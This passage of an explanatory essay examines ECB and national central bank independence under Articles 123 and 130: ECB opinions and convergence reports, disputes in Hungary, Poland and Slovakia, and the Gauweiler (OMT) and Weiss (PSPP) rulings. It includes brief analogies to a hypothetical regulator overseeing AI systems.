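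Litigation comes late, so the ECB tries to stop harmful laws before parliaments pass them. National authorities must consult it on draft legislation in its fields of competence, and a 1998 Council decision requires member states to ensure they do. The ECB then publishes an opinion. Subjects have included central bankers' pay, taxes on a central bank's unrealised gains, and plans to move gold reserves from a central bank's balance sheet to the state. The ECB regards such gold transfers as a way round the ban on monetary financing. Governments do not have to follow its opinions, but an opinion gives domestic opponents of a law an authoritative text to quote and shows the government which arguments it would face in court.

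The other tool is the convergence report. At least every two years, the ECB and the Commission each report on whether the countries due to adopt the euro are ready, including whether their central bank laws comply with Articles 130 and 131. Denmark, which has an exemption from the euro, has had no such check since 1998.

The ECB checks whether outsiders have any right to approve, suspend, annul or delay a national central bank's decisions on ESCB tasks. Even a duty to consult the government before a decision is a breach, although an exchange of views is allowed. The ECB makes an exception for review by independent courts, but that exception became awkward in 2020, when Germany's Constitutional Court issued its own order to the Bundesbank.

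In June 2026 the ECB found that none of the five countries it examined had fully compatible laws. Many of its objections are technical, but some concern real levers of influence:

- In the Czech Republic, the lower house of parliament can reject the central bank's report on monetary developments and require a new one that meets its demands.
- Hungary bars members of the central bank's rate-setting council from their duties, without pay, if they fail to file a declaration of wealth. The ECB considers this a temporary removal on a ground that Article 14.2 does not contain.
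- Poland caps the pay of most central bank staff at 60% of the governor's salary and gives the bank no proper say in exceptions.
- Romania's central bank has to transfer 80% of its net revenue to the state every month. If it makes a profit early in the year and losses later, the early payments amount to a loan to the government.
- The Swedish parliament has to approve the way the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, specifies its own inflation objective.

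A country that wants the euro has a strong reason to fix such defects. FX News Group's *ECB assessment paves way for Bulgaria to introduce the euro* reports that Bulgaria met the legal requirements in the ECB's 2025 assessment. Bulgaria joined in January 2026. Countries in no hurry to join can leave the defects in place, because the main penalty for a bad report is staying out of the euro. The Commission could sue them, but the same findings recur in successive reports. The ECB has, for example, objected to the wording of the Hungarian governor's oath since 2010.

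These findings concern the text of the law more than how politicians behave. Few people would say that the Swedish government controls the Riksbank, for example. The reports also stop when a country adopts the euro, and both Latvia and Slovenia had done so before their disputes began. In those two countries, the threat came from criminal investigators and a later compensation law, which an earlier check of the central bank's statute could hardly have caught.

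### Recent disputes in Hungary, Poland and Slovakia

In December 2024 Hungary passed a law on the resilience of critical entities, meaning organisations whose failure would disrupt essential services. The law and a government decree put the central bank under government supervision. Officials could decide which parts of the bank counted as critical infrastructure, approve or reject its resilience plan, order exercises, inspect the bank and fine it. The ECB concluded that this fundamentally restricted the bank's freedom to decide how to prepare for disruptions. An amendment in force since January 2026 exempts the bank from these powers when it provides certain essential services. The decree still defines the exempt tasks differently from the law, and the ECB wants the decree changed.

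The government gained powers to inspect and punish the central bank by applying a general security law to it, because the bank runs important infrastructure. No minister had asked for lower interest rates. An AI overseer with its own secure computers and secret files would be just as natural a candidate for such a law.

In Poland, the law automatically suspends the central bank governor if the Sejm, the lower house, indicts the governor before the State Tribunal, a special court that tries senior officials. After the Latvian ruling, such a suspension would probably count as a removal that the Court of Justice can review. In March 2024, deputies from the governing coalition asked the Sejm to begin proceedings against the governor, Adam Glapiński. Among other things, they accused him of illegally financing the previous government through bond purchases, which he denied. Two months earlier,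 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had held that an absolute majority of deputies was not enough to suspend a governor. The ECB objects that the law also seems to allow removal for even a minor violation of a statute. It asks Poland to clarify the text and, until then, to read it in line with Article 14.2.

Another weakness is that Article 14.2 leaves unclear whether a governor can be dismissed for misconduct before taking office. In May 2025 a Slovak court convicted Peter Kažimír, the governor of the country's central bank, of offering a tax official a €48,000 bribe to speed up tax refunds for six companies. The accusation concerned his time as finance minister. He maintained his innocence and appealed to the Supreme Court that August (Bloomberg Law's *ECB's Kazimir Appeals Bribery Conviction at Slovak Supreme Court* (2025)).

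Kažimír's six-year term also ended in June 2025, and he stayed on because the country had not appointed a successor. A governor in that position has little protection, since politicians can end the arrangement without grounds whenever they agree on a replacement. The ECB says that states must appoint successors in time, but Article 14.2 sets no deadline.

### How long the protection took to work

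In all three cases about national measures, the judges sided with the central bank on the main point. The delays varied considerably.

| Measure | What happened in the meantime | Time until a remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on Latvia's governor, February 2018 | Latvia had no vote for about five months, and the governor stayed out of office throughout | One year |
| Police seizure in Slovenia, July 2016 | The police already had the documents | Four years and five months |
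| Slovenia's compensation law, in force from December 2019 | The national Constitutional Court suspended the law in 2020 | Two years and nine months |
| Hungary's law on critical entities, December 2024 | Government bodies had powers to inspect and fine the central bank | About a year, with one gap left |
| Sweden's central bank legislation, due by June 1998 | Parliament kept a say over the inflation objective | None after 28 years |

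The compensation dispute could wait almost three years because a national court had suspended the law. The ruling on the Slovenian documents came after more than four years, when it could only deter future searches. A year is also a long time for a governor to be absent, and a government that wanted a particular governor out of the way during a crisis might be willing to lose at the Court of Justice later.

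The treaty protection therefore works best against lasting measures. A government would find it difficult to take over its central bank permanently, because the ECB can sue in its own name and judges outside the country decide the case. Protection against a short interruption depends largely on interim court orders. The ECB brought its Latvian case in April 2018 and obtained an order by late July, which restored Latvia's vote but did not let its governor return to his duties.

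## What did the Court of Justice decide in Gauweiler?

Gauweiler was about the ECB's promise to buy the bonds of euro countries in financial trouble. In the Latvian and Slovenian cases, national authorities had interfered with a central bank. Here the complaint was that the ECB itself had exceeded its powers, and that because it was independent, no elected politician could order it to stop. On 16 June 2015 the Court of Justice ruled that the ECB could make and carry out the promise, within limits on how it bought the bonds.

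### Outright Monetary Transactions

In the summer of 2012 many investors doubted that the euro would survive. A country that left it might repay its bonds in a new, weaker currency, so investors demanded extra interest from the countries that seemed most likely to leave. The extra interest made those countries' debts harder to repay, which made them even more likely to leave. On 26 July Mario Draghi, then the ECB's president, said that within its mandate the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro.

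On 6 September the ECB set out its plan in a press release, which the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Gauweiler and Others* (2015) reproduces. Under Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT), the Eurosystem could buy a country's bonds from the investors who held them. The main terms were these:

- The country needed a programme with the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), the euro area's permanent rescue fund, or with its temporary predecessor, and had to meet the economic conditions of that programme.
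- Purchases would concentrate on bonds with a maturity of one to three years.
- The ECB set no limit in advance on the amount.
- If the country later reduced its debts, the ECB would bear losses on the same terms as private bondholders.
- The ECB would withdraw as much money from the banking system as its purchases had added.

The ECB's stated reason for OMT was narrower than saving the euro. It said that OMT would repair the transmission mechanism, the path from the central bank's interest rate to the wider economy. That rate normally reaches firms and households through the banks, and what a bank pays to borrow depends heavily on what its government pays. When investors feared a break-up of the euro, a rate cut therefore did little for borrowers in the countries under pressure.

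*Opinion of Advocate General Cruz Villalón* (2015) notes that the announcement of the OMT programme alone brought interest rates down, and that nobody in the case denied this. The ECB did not buy any bonds under the programme between the announcement and the last judgment on it, in June 2016.

### The German court's first reference

The German Constitutional Court cannot hear complaints directly against the ECB. OMT's opponents therefore accused the German government and the Bundestag of failing to act against the programme. These opponents included the conservative Bundestag member Peter Gauweiler, a group with more than 11,000 supporters, and the parliamentary party of the left-wing Die Linke.

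All of them argued that OMT was economic policy, which the treaties leave mainly to the member states, but they had different reasons. Gauweiler said the ECB's real aim was to save the euro by pooling national debts, which might make taxpayers in one country pay for another's debts. Johann Heinrich von Stein, another complainant, thought the high interest rates were genuine market prices, which the ECB had no right to correct. Die Linke objected to the economic effects of the rescue programmes and said the ECB was meddling in economic policy by supporting those programmes.

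In January 2014 the German judges voted six to two to refer questions to the Court of Justice for the first time. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Principal proceedings ESM/ECB* (2014), a summary by its press office, they already thought OMT probably went beyond monetary policy because its immediate aim was to narrow the gaps between countries' interest rates, and because it covered only selected countries and ran alongside the rescue programmes. The Bundesbank had told them that the gaps reflected investors' doubts about whether some governments would control their budgets. The judges reasoned that if the ECB could buy bonds whenever transmission was disrupted, it could buy a government's debt whenever that government's creditworthiness fell, and little would remain of Article 123.

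Under the German court's case law, an EU act is ultra vires only if the breach of powers is manifest and shifts power significantly away from the member states. The judges thought OMT would meet this test if their reading of the treaties was right. The Bundesbank would then have to stay out of the programme, and the government and the Bundestag would have to oppose it or seek a treaty change to authorise it.

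But the judges also thought OMT might be lawful if it could be read to mean that the ECB would not undermine the rescue programmes' conditions, would refuse to take part in a debt reduction, would not buy unlimited amounts of bonds and would avoid interfering with bond prices where possible. They thought the ECB's statements at their hearing pointed towards this reading.

The two dissenting judges would have dismissed the case. Gertrude Lübbe-Wolff wrote that politicians must choose how to respond when an EU body oversteps its powers, since the options range from protesting to leaving the euro. Michael Gerhardt doubted that a breach could be manifest when monetary and economic policy overlap so much. He also thought the Bundestag's silence showed that its majority supported the rescue policy, not that democracy had failed.

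The programme existed only as a press release and some drafts when the courts reviewed it. The Federal Constitutional Court relied on a German rule that lets people sue early to prevent harm that a court could not undo later, and the ECB had told the judges that it could settle the remaining details very quickly. In Luxembourg, Cruz Villalón added that announcements are now one of a central bank's main instruments. If judges could review only formal decisions, a central bank could avoid review by acting through press conferences.

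### Monetary or economic policy?

Eleven governments took part in the case before the Court of Justice, and all of them, including Germany's, defended OMT. Italy argued that the Court should refuse to answer because the German judges did not accept that its answer would bind them. The Court replied that its preliminary rulings bind the national court, and went on to consider the substance.

The treaties do not define monetary policy, but they state its aims, chiefly price stability, and the ESCB Statute lists its instruments. The Court therefore classified measures mainly by their aims, with the instruments as a second test. It had used this approach in 2012 in Pringle, an Irish member of parliament's challenge to the euro area's rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism (ESM). The Court held that the ESM belonged to economic policy because its aim was the stability of the euro area as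 a whole.

The Court held that OMT passed the test and counted as monetary policy. The ECB's stated aim was to repair the transmission of its monetary policy and keep that policy the same across the euro area. The Court reasoned that a central bank cannot keep prices stable in countries where its decisions have no effect, so the repair served the treaty's main objective of price stability. OMT might also help to stabilise the euro area, but indirect effects of this kind do not turn a monetary measure into economic policy. OMT also used an ordinary monetary policy instrument, because Article 18 of the Statute allows central banks to buy securities in the markets. The treaties do not require every purchase programme to cover all euro-area countries.

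Awkwardly, the same purchase can be economic policy when the ESM makes it and monetary policy when the ECB does. The Court openly accepted this and called the difference in aims decisive. The test therefore depends a good deal on how judges establish an institution's aim, and here they began with the ECB's press release.

### Proportionality and the duty to give reasons

The Court then asked whether OMT was suitable for its aim and went no further than the aim required. It gave the ECB broad discretion on both points because the bank had to make forecasts and technical choices. The judges looked for a "manifest error of assessment" in the ECB's account of the crisis and found none. The Bundesbank's different explanation for the interest rates did not change that finding. The Court said that monetary policy is usually controversial and that it could require only that the ECB analyse the situation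 carefully and accurately.

OMT also had to be no broader than necessary. The Court noted that it covered only bonds of up to three years, issued by countries that had a rescue programme and could again borrow from investors, and that purchases had to stop once they had achieved their purpose. Given these restrictions, the ECB did not have to set a ceiling on purchases in advance, since a ceiling might have made the programme less effective. A speculator who knows the ceiling can bet that the ECB will reach it and have to stop buying. The judges spent only one sentence on the balance between OMT's benefits and drawbacks, finding that the ECB had weighed the interests at stake.

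In return for this discretion, the Court required the ECB to examine all the relevant facts carefully and impartially and to give adequate reasons for its decisions. These requirements could be demanding, but the judges did not apply them strictly here and found the press release and the draft legal texts sufficient. Cruz Villalón had pointed out that the press release contained almost nothing about the emergency that was supposed to justify OMT, and that he had to rely on Draghi's remarks to journalists and on what the ECB later told the Court. He wanted the ECB to publish specific evidence, before it bought any bonds, that transmission had broken down, and to keep secret only what it had to.

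### How a bond purchase can evade Article 123

Article 123 mentions only direct purchases, but the Court held that buying bonds from investors is also unlawful if it has the same effect as buying them directly from the government. It has that effect when investors know for certain that the ECB will buy a bond soon after the government issues it, because they then act as intermediaries.

A simple example shows how. Suppose that investors would pay a government €90 for a bond on its own merits, and that the ECB would pay €98 for it a week later. If investors give a probability *p* to the ECB's purchase and ignore other risks, they will offer the government about

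$$98p + 90(1-p).$$

If buyers are certain that the ECB will later purchase the bond (*p* = 1), the government receives €98, just as if the ECB had bought it directly. If they put the chance at one in four, the government receives €92, which still includes a subsidy, though a smaller one.

The ECB told the Court that it would leave a minimum period between a bond's issue and its purchase, and would not announce its purchases or their size in advance. These safeguards keep *p* well below one and expose investors to price changes while they wait. The Court accepted that purchases would still influence the price governments get for their bonds, and regarded some influence as inevitable. The treaties permit purchases in the market, and monetary policy always affects governments' borrowing costs.

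These safeguards are in some tension with how OMT worked in practice. Interest rates fell in 2012 because investors came to believe that the ECB would step in if necessary, yet the programme was lawful only if they could not be sure of it. The Court's answer depends on the ECB's diagnosis that an unjustified fear of a break-up had lowered bond prices. If that was right, an announcement that removed the fear corrected the prices and did not subsidise the government.

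The judges also considered the purpose of Article 123, which is to make governments run sound budgets. OMT would defeat that purpose if governments could borrow freely and count on the ECB to buy their bonds. The Court found that several features prevented this. A government could not be sure that the ECB would buy, and the ECB could sell the bonds it held at any time or stop buying if the government issued more short-term debt to exploit the programme. The government also had to comply with its rescue programme.

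### Did the conditions make the ECB dependent on governments?

The last of those features creates a problem for the ECB's independence, because the ECB has in effect made OMT, its most powerful crisis instrument, depend partly on politicians' consent. The euro area's governments run the ESM, and they normally have to agree unanimously before it helps a country. If they refuse, or take months to negotiate, the ECB cannot use OMT, however badly transmission has broken down.

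The Court of Justice replied that the ECB had chosen this condition in a "wholly independent manner". A rescue programme also did not oblige the ECB to buy anything, because the ECB needed a monetary reason for each intervention. Governments could therefore prevent purchases but not order them. The ECB went further and argued that it could drop the condition whenever it liked.

This is a convincing reading of Article 130, since nobody had instructed the ECB. But the Court also counted the condition among the guarantees that made OMT compatible with Article 123. If the ECB dropped it, opponents could argue that the programme was no longer the one the Court had approved. The ECB may therefore find it hard to give up a condition it adopted freely, and governments would keep an influence that Article 130 was supposed to deny them.

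Cruz Villalón was more worried about the ECB's influence on governments. The ECB, the Commission and the International Monetary Fund formed the troika, which negotiated the conditions of rescue programmes and checked whether countries met them. Under OMT, the ECB might help to write a country's conditions, judge its compliance and then decide whether to buy its bonds. The purchases could then become a means of enforcing spending cuts or labour market reforms, which are economic policy. He reasoned that a central bank may tie its purchases to conditions set by a third party, but that here the third party "is not really a third party".

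His remedy was for the ECB to withdraw from all direct involvement in a country's programme as soon as it activated OMT for that country. It could still receive information and give its views. The Court did not adopt this condition. It said the link to rescue programmes merely stopped monetary policy from working against economic policy, and that any effect on governments' willingness to comply was indirect. Hinarejos (2015) observes in *Gauweiler and the Outright Monetary Transactions Programme* that the judges did not mention the ECB's role in the troika.

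The judgment's silence on this point is a weakness. An indirect effect is easier to excuse when someone other than the ECB has set the conditions. The Advocate General's solution would have somewhat reduced the ECB's control over the programmes, but it would have made the ECB's claim to pursue only monetary aims more credible.

### Does the test let the ECB define its own mandate?

Critics said the Court had accepted the ECB's description of its own aims. Stiftung Marktwirtschaft (2016), a German free-market foundation, concluded in a study published before the final German ruling that the judgment dismantled the limits of the ECB's mandate and weakened the ban on monetary financing. On this view, almost any bond purchase can pass as monetary policy if the ECB first finds that the transmission of its policy is disrupted, and only the ECB decides whether it is.

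The German Constitutional Court had conceded in 1993 that the ECB's independence weakens democratic control. In its 2016 ruling, it concluded that the ECB's powers should therefore be narrow and that judges should police them strictly. Parliament can respond when a minister exceeds their powers, but no parliament can discipline the ECB, so the courts are the main check on it. The German judges complained that the Court of Justice had not answered this point.

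The usual reply is that judges lack the expertise. Cruz Villalón warned that a court examining monetary policy too closely might end up replacing the central bank. He thought the ECB should have the benefit of the doubt on technical questions because the treaties had given the task to the body with the knowledge and experience. Hinarejos also sees good reason for restraint, and notes that most commentators on the German reference had favoured checking only whether the ECB's reasoning was rational. She adds that any line between monetary and economic policy is somewhat arbitrary, and blames the treaties for dividing two things that economists do not separate.

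The disagreement between the ECB and the Bundesbank supports this reply up to a point. Two expert institutions had studied the same interest rates and reached opposite conclusions, and a court was poorly placed to say which was right. But a court can ask for the evidence behind a claim without deciding between economists. The Advocate General's demand for published proof of a disruption would have done this, but unfortunately the Court did not adopt it. Judges would face a similar choice over an AI overseer, whose decisions would also rest on disputed technical forecasts. If judges deferred to it, companies would find its decisions harder to overturn, but it would also be freer to expand its own powers.

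Close judicial review is also a problem for democracy, because it moves decisions from unelected central bankers to unelected judges. Hinarejos suggests that OMT was one of several small steps that together changed the monetary union, and that changes of this size should ideally come through democratic politics. She does not conclude that the Court should have struck down the programme.

### Conditional acceptance in Germany

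The case returned to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which dismissed the complaints on 21 June 2016. The court's *Constitutional complaints and Organstreit proceedings against the OMT programme* (2016) reports that the judges had "serious objections" to the Court of Justice's judgment. They thought the Court of Justice had accepted the ECB's aims without testing the facts behind them, and had considered each suspicious feature of OMT separately instead of together.

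The German judges followed the judgment anyway because they found that the Court of Justice had stayed within its task of interpreting the treaties and had turned the ECB's assurances into binding limits. With those limits, OMT did not "manifestly" exceed the ECB's powers. The Bundesbank could take part only if the Eurosystem met six conditions, and the German government and the Bundestag had to monitor any purchases for risks to the federal budget.

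The judges presented these conditions as the Court of Justice's own. Wieland writes in *More distance of the Federal Constitutional Court to the ECJ's reasoning* that they were an interpretation rather than a copy, and a comparison supports this.

| Issue | German reference, 2014 | Court of Justice, 2015 | German judgment, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Probably no unlimited purchases | No ceiling needed in advance | A limit from the outset |
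| Timing and announcements | Avoid interfering with prices where possible | A waiting period and no advance notice | A waiting period fixed from the outset and no advance notice |
| Holding bonds until they mature | A sign that the ECB is evading Article 123 | Allowed if the programme's aims require it | Only in exceptional cases |
| Sharing losses in a debt reduction | Probably unlawful | An acceptable risk | Not among the six conditions |

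The German conditions are stricter on the amount of bonds bought and on holding them to maturity. The difference in amount may matter less than it seems, because the ECB had told the Court of Justice that it would set internal limits and keep them secret. But if the ECB had activated OMT without meeting the German conditions, the Bundesbank would have had to choose between the ECB's instructions, which the Statute obliges it to follow, and a judgment of Germany's highest court. The ECB never used OMT, but its use of another bond programme led to an open clash between the two courts in 2020.

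## Why did Germany's Constitutional Court reject the Weiss judgment, and what followed?

In Weiss, decided in December 2018, the Court of Justice upheld the Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP), under which the Eurosystem bought more than €2 trillion of bonds, mostly euro-area government debt held by investors. On 5 May 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court refused to follow that judgment. It held that the ECB and the Court of Justice had both acted beyond their powers (ultra vires), and it told the Bundesbank to stop taking part within three months unless the ECB properly justified the programme. The ECB then handed over documents, the Bundestag declared itself satisfied, and the Bundesbank kept buying bonds.

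The German court had claimed the power to disregard such acts since 1993 but had never used it against an EU institution. A Czech court had refused to follow a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice in 2012, in a dispute about pensions, and a Danish court had done the same in 2016, in a dispute about age discrimination. The German case concerned the monetary policy of the whole euro area and the central bank of its largest economy.

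### How the programme worked

In December 2014, consumer prices in the euro area were 0.2% lower than a year earlier. The ECB wanted inflation of just under 2%, and it feared that households and firms would put off spending if they expected prices to keep falling. Its interest rates were already close to zero, so it turned to buying bonds on a large scale. Such purchases lower longer-term interest rates and leave the sellers with cash to lend or invest elsewhere, which should increase spending and push prices up.

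The ECB announced the PSPP on 22 January 2015, and the Eurosystem began buying on 9 March. The PSPP was the largest of four programmes that shared a monthly target.

| Period | Average monthly purchases, all four programmes |
|---|---|
| March 2015 to March 2016 | €60 billion |
| April 2016 to March 2017 | €80 billion |
| April to December 2017 | €60 billion |
| January to September 2018 | €30 billion |
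| October to December 2018 | €15 billion |
| January to October 2019 | Only replacement of maturing bonds |
| From November 2019 | €20 billion |

By 8 November 2019 the Eurosystem had bought €2,558 billion of securities, 82% of them under the PSPP. Under the earlier OMT programme, the ECB had promised to help particular countries in trouble, but it never had to do so. The PSPP covered nearly the whole euro area, and investors knew roughly how much the ECB would buy each month.

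The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 5 May 2020* (2020) describes the rules that limited the purchases. The Eurosystem could hold at most 33% of a government's outstanding bonds and at most 33% of any single issue (25% until November 2015), so most of the bonds would stay with private investors. A government also needed a minimum credit rating for its bonds to qualify, unless it was in a rescue programme and the ECB made an exception.

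The national central banks divided their purchases according to the capital key, which is each bank's share in the ECB's capital and reflects its country's population and economic output. The Bundesbank's share was 26.4%. Each bank bought its own country's bonds, so a government that borrowed more did not get more help. For 80% of the Eurosystem's purchases, the central bank that bought the bonds would bear any loss alone. The central banks shared the risk on the other 20%, which consisted of bonds bought by the ECB and bonds issued by European institutions.

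### Why the Court of Justice upheld it

The complainants in Germany included the businessman Heinrich Weiss, Peter Gauweiler, and a group of more than 1,700 people. In July 2017 the German judges suspended the case and sent questions to the EU Court of Justice. They suspected that a programme of this size was economic policy at least as much as monetary policy. They thought the ECB could not call the programme's effects on government budgets and banks "indirect" when it had foreseen and accepted them.

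The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The ECB's PSPP programme for the purchase of government bonds* (2018) announced that the ECB had stayed within its mandate. As in Gauweiler, the Court looked mainly at the programme's aim and its instruments. The aim was to bring inflation back towards 2%, and the ESCB Statute expressly allows central banks to trade securities. The Court rejected the German view that foreseeable indirect effects on the economy could turn a measure into economic policy. A central bank can raise inflation only by changing how much people borrow, invest and save, so it always foresees such effects, and under the German view the ECB could hardly do anything. The Court's argument seems right, and the German judges never answered it well.

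On proportionality, the Court of Justice accepted the ECB's evidence, including studies and the experience of other central banks, that large purchases could raise inflation. It also accepted that no milder means were available, since interest rates were near their floor and the ECB was already buying private assets. The programme was temporary and limited in volume, and it did not favour particular countries. On each point the Court checked only for manifest errors, as it had in Gauweiler.

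The Court said much less about whether the benefits justified the drawbacks. It said the ECB had weighed the interests involved, then discussed only one drawback, the risk that central banks would lose money on the bonds. It did not mention effects on savers or house prices.

The ECB had published its monthly purchase volume in advance, which raised a monetary financing problem because the Court had treated the lack of such announcements as a safeguard in Gauweiler. In Weiss, it reasoned that announcements made the PSPP more effective, so the ECB needed to buy less. Investors still could not be sure that the ECB would buy any particular bond, because of the 33% limits and a secret waiting period after each issue. The German judges had also asked whether the central banks could share all their losses. The Court declined to answer because the ECB had no such plan.

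### The German judgment

The German judges held a two-day hearing in July 2019. The ECB's president had answered written questions, but the bank did not attend. Just over nine months later, the judges ruled seven to one that parts of the Weiss judgment did not bind them.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted that interpreting EU law is primarily a matter for the Court of Justice, which must have some margin of error. By its own standard, the German court has to follow a ruling even where there are weighty arguments against it, and may depart from one only if it is arbitrary from an objective standpoint. According to the court's *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020), the review of proportionality in Weiss was "not comprehensible" and arbitrary in this sense.

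German lawyers ask whether a measure is suitable and necessary, and then, as a third step, whether its benefits are in reasonable proportion to the harm. Closing a motorway to give one nearby household a quiet night would fail the third step, even if there were no other way to do it. The German judges complained that the Court of Justice had made this step almost meaningless and had accepted the ECB's account of its own aims without testing it. Under that approach, they wrote, the ECB could choose any means it considered suitable, even if the benefit was slight and the damage great.

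The judges listed effects that the ECB should have weighed, though they did not decide that these effects outweighed the benefits. Governments could borrow more cheaply and might put off reforms. Banks could improve their balance sheets by selling risky bonds to the Eurosystem. Savers and private pension schemes lost income, house and share prices rose, and cheap credit kept unprofitable companies in business.

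Because they had held that the relevant part of Weiss was not binding, the German judges reviewed the ECB's decisions themselves. They found no sign that the Governing Council had weighed the programme's monetary benefits against its economic effects, or explained how it had done so. They therefore held that the ECB had breached the principle of proportionality and exceeded its powers. They left open whether the programme would prove proportionate once the ECB had weighed these effects.

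The complainants lost on monetary financing, although the judges had serious doubts about that part of Weiss too. For example, the Court of Justice knew only that the waiting period lasted "days rather than weeks". The ECB had offered more information, but the Court had not asked for it. Witnesses in Karlsruhe said that market participants assumed a period of five to 14 days, and that revealing the length afterwards would do no harm. Still, the German judges found no manifest breach of Article 123. They gave most weight to the 33% limit and the capital key. They also warned that a later decision by the central banks to share all losses on these bonds would violate Germany's constitution.

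The judgment required the German government and the Bundestag to take steps to get the ECB to assess the programme's proportionality. It also barred the Bundesbank from buying bonds under the PSPP after a transition of at most three months, unless the Governing Council adopted a new decision showing, with comprehensible reasons, that the economic effects were not disproportionate. Without that decision, the Bundesbank would also have to sell the bonds it already held, under a possibly long-term plan coordinated with the other central banks.

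If the Bundesbank had withdrawn, the programme would have lost its largest national buyer. Other central banks might have bought German bonds instead, because the Governing Council could allow exceptions to the rule that each national central bank buys its own country's bonds. The open refusal of the euro area's largest central bank to carry out a common decision would probably have done more damage than the loss of its purchases.

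### The argument from democracy

The complaints depended on the right to vote, which, according to the Federal Constitutional Court, protects Germans against being governed by an authority they cannot influence. The German people, through the Bundestag, agreed to give the EU certain powers. If an EU body takes more, no voter has agreed to the excess. The underlying rule, called the principle of conferral, is that the EU has only the powers that the member states have given it.

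The ECB's independence makes it a special case. The court had accepted that independence in 1993 as an exception to democratic control, and it now repeated its 2016 view that the exception calls for a narrow mandate and full judicial review. In its view, Article 130 protects how the ECB uses its powers but does not let the ECB decide how far they reach. A test that looks only for manifest errors would allow the bank to extend its mandate gradually, without anyone noticing at first.

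The judges also argued that a wide mandate would endanger the independence that Article 130 guarantees, because more people would have a reason to put pressure on the ECB if it could pursue economic policy. They feared that the ECB might become unable to end a very large programme without endangering the monetary union, and so come to depend on the politics of the countries whose bonds it held. An AI overseer would likewise attract lobbying from many more ministries and companies if it could restrict systems for their effects on jobs and competition as well as on safety.

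This is a good argument for a narrow mandate, but a weaker one about who should enforce the limits. A court in one member state is not accountable to voters in the other countries either, and its ruling affected their interest rates too. Stricter review returns the decision to parliament only if the judges leave parliament something to decide. The German judges did so to some extent, because the government and the Bundestag could choose how to approach the ECB.

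### Objections to the judgment

According to European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB’s Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)*, the Court of Justice responded on 8 May 2020 by restating that it alone can declare that an EU institution has violated EU law. It had ruled in 1987 that national courts may not declare EU acts invalid, because EU law must apply uniformly. If each country's highest court could review the ECB, German judges might order it to give more weight to savers while judges elsewhere ordered it to give more weight to the unemployed, and it could not follow both orders with a single monetary policy.

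The German judges conceded that this was a real danger, but replied that if national courts gave up all review, EU institutions could in effect amend the treaties by interpreting them, without the ratification that Article 48 TEU requires. Neither side can refute the other from the text of the treaties, and the system works only as long as national courts hardly ever use the power they claim. Poland's prime minister praised the 2020 German ruling, and in October 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal declared parts of the EU treaties incompatible with the Polish constitution. The German ruling was a convenient precedent, even though it had objected only to how one judgment handled proportionality, while the Polish tribunal attacked basic principles of EU law.

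Other objections concern the judgment's reasoning. Under Article 5 TEU, conferral governs the limits of the EU's powers and proportionality governs their use. A disproportionate measure would therefore normally be a wrongful use of a power the institution has, but the German judges treated proportionality as a limit on the power itself. They had some basis for this in Gauweiler, where the Court of Justice had also made proportionality a condition for monetary policy measures. They took this to mean that a strict proportionality test had to offset a generous reading of the mandate.

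The German judges also accused the Court of Justice of departing from its practice in "virtually all other areas of EU law", citing cases on discrimination and trade barriers in which it had looked at the real effects of a rule. Yet elsewhere in the same judgment they said that the Court of Justice does not generally carry out the third step of the German test. They also admitted that its mix of broad discretion and light review might well match its traditional case law in other areas. If the Court of Justice was following its common practice, it is hard to see how its approach was arbitrary.

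In Weiss, the Court of Justice had pointed to published accounts of the Governing Council's meetings, which showed that the council had considered side effects, including the effect on national budgets. The German judges reproduced this passage in their own judgment but still concluded that no public statement by the ECB even hinted at a balancing exercise. A discussion of side effects is surely at least a hint of balancing, even though mentioning an effect is not the same as weighing it.

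Finally, the judgment left unclear what the ECB was supposed to weigh. The treaty makes price stability the ECB's primary objective, and lets it support general economic policy only without prejudice to that objective. A central bank that accepted inflation below its target to protect savers' income might be accused of pursuing economic policy, which the German judges wanted to prevent. The judges answered that a body can take an effect into account without having a mandate to pursue it. For example, a road builder can count the trees it fells without having a mandate for nature conservation. But they did not explain how much weight such effects could have against the primary objective.

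On balance, the German court had a fair complaint. The last step of the reasoning in Weiss was thin, and an institution that spends €2 trillion can be expected to describe the drawbacks publicly. But many judgments are thinly reasoned, and under its own standard the German court needed much more than that to refuse to follow one.

### Is a court order an instruction?

Article 130 forbids central banks from taking instructions from EU institutions, governments or "any other body". A court is a body in the ordinary sense of the word, and the German judges told the Bundesbank to stop buying bonds. The same order from a finance minister would plainly have breached the article.

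The usual answer is that a judge who applies the law is not giving instructions. The Court of Justice had held in the OLAF case that independence does not place the ECB outside the law, and someone has to decide disputes about what the law requires. If every court order counted as an instruction, a central bank could ignore a ruling on unpaid wages or a breach of contract. When the ECB itself checks national laws, it accepts review by independent courts.

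That answer assumes that the court has jurisdiction. German courts can review the Bundesbank's employment contracts, but under EU law only the Court of Justice may decide whether an ECB decision is valid. Article 14.3 of the ESCB Statute also requires the Bundesbank to follow the ECB's guidelines and instructions, so a national court that orders the Bundesbank to disregard them exceeds its jurisdiction under EU law. Lawyers would probably treat such an order mainly as a breach of the rules on jurisdiction and primacy, but it has the same practical effect as an instruction that Article 130 forbids. The article would protect little if a state could use its courts to give instructions that its ministers may not give.

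The content of the order also matters. Forbidding the ECB to buy bonds directly from a government sets a limit, while allowing bond purchases only if it has weighed the interests of savers comes closer to making the policy decision itself. The German judges tried to avoid making that decision by leaving the weighing to the ECB and asking only for reasons, but their deadline still gave the other members of the Governing Council a strong motive to satisfy Germany.

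If the Bundesbank obeyed the German court, the ECB could take it to the Court of Justice under Article 271 TFEU for failing in its duties, but if it disobeyed, it would defy the highest court in its own country. The treaty's guarantee of independence did not prevent this conflict, because both sides claimed to be following the treaty.

The judgment raises a separate problem under Article 130, in which governments promise not to seek to influence central bankers in the performance of their tasks. The court nevertheless required the German government to take steps so that the ECB would carry out an assessment. The judges addressed this in one sentence, citing their earlier case law and stating that the duty does not conflict with the independence of the ECB or the Bundesbank. A commentary published by Just Money called it dangerous to order the German government "to work on the ECB" for the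 sake of German savings accounts.

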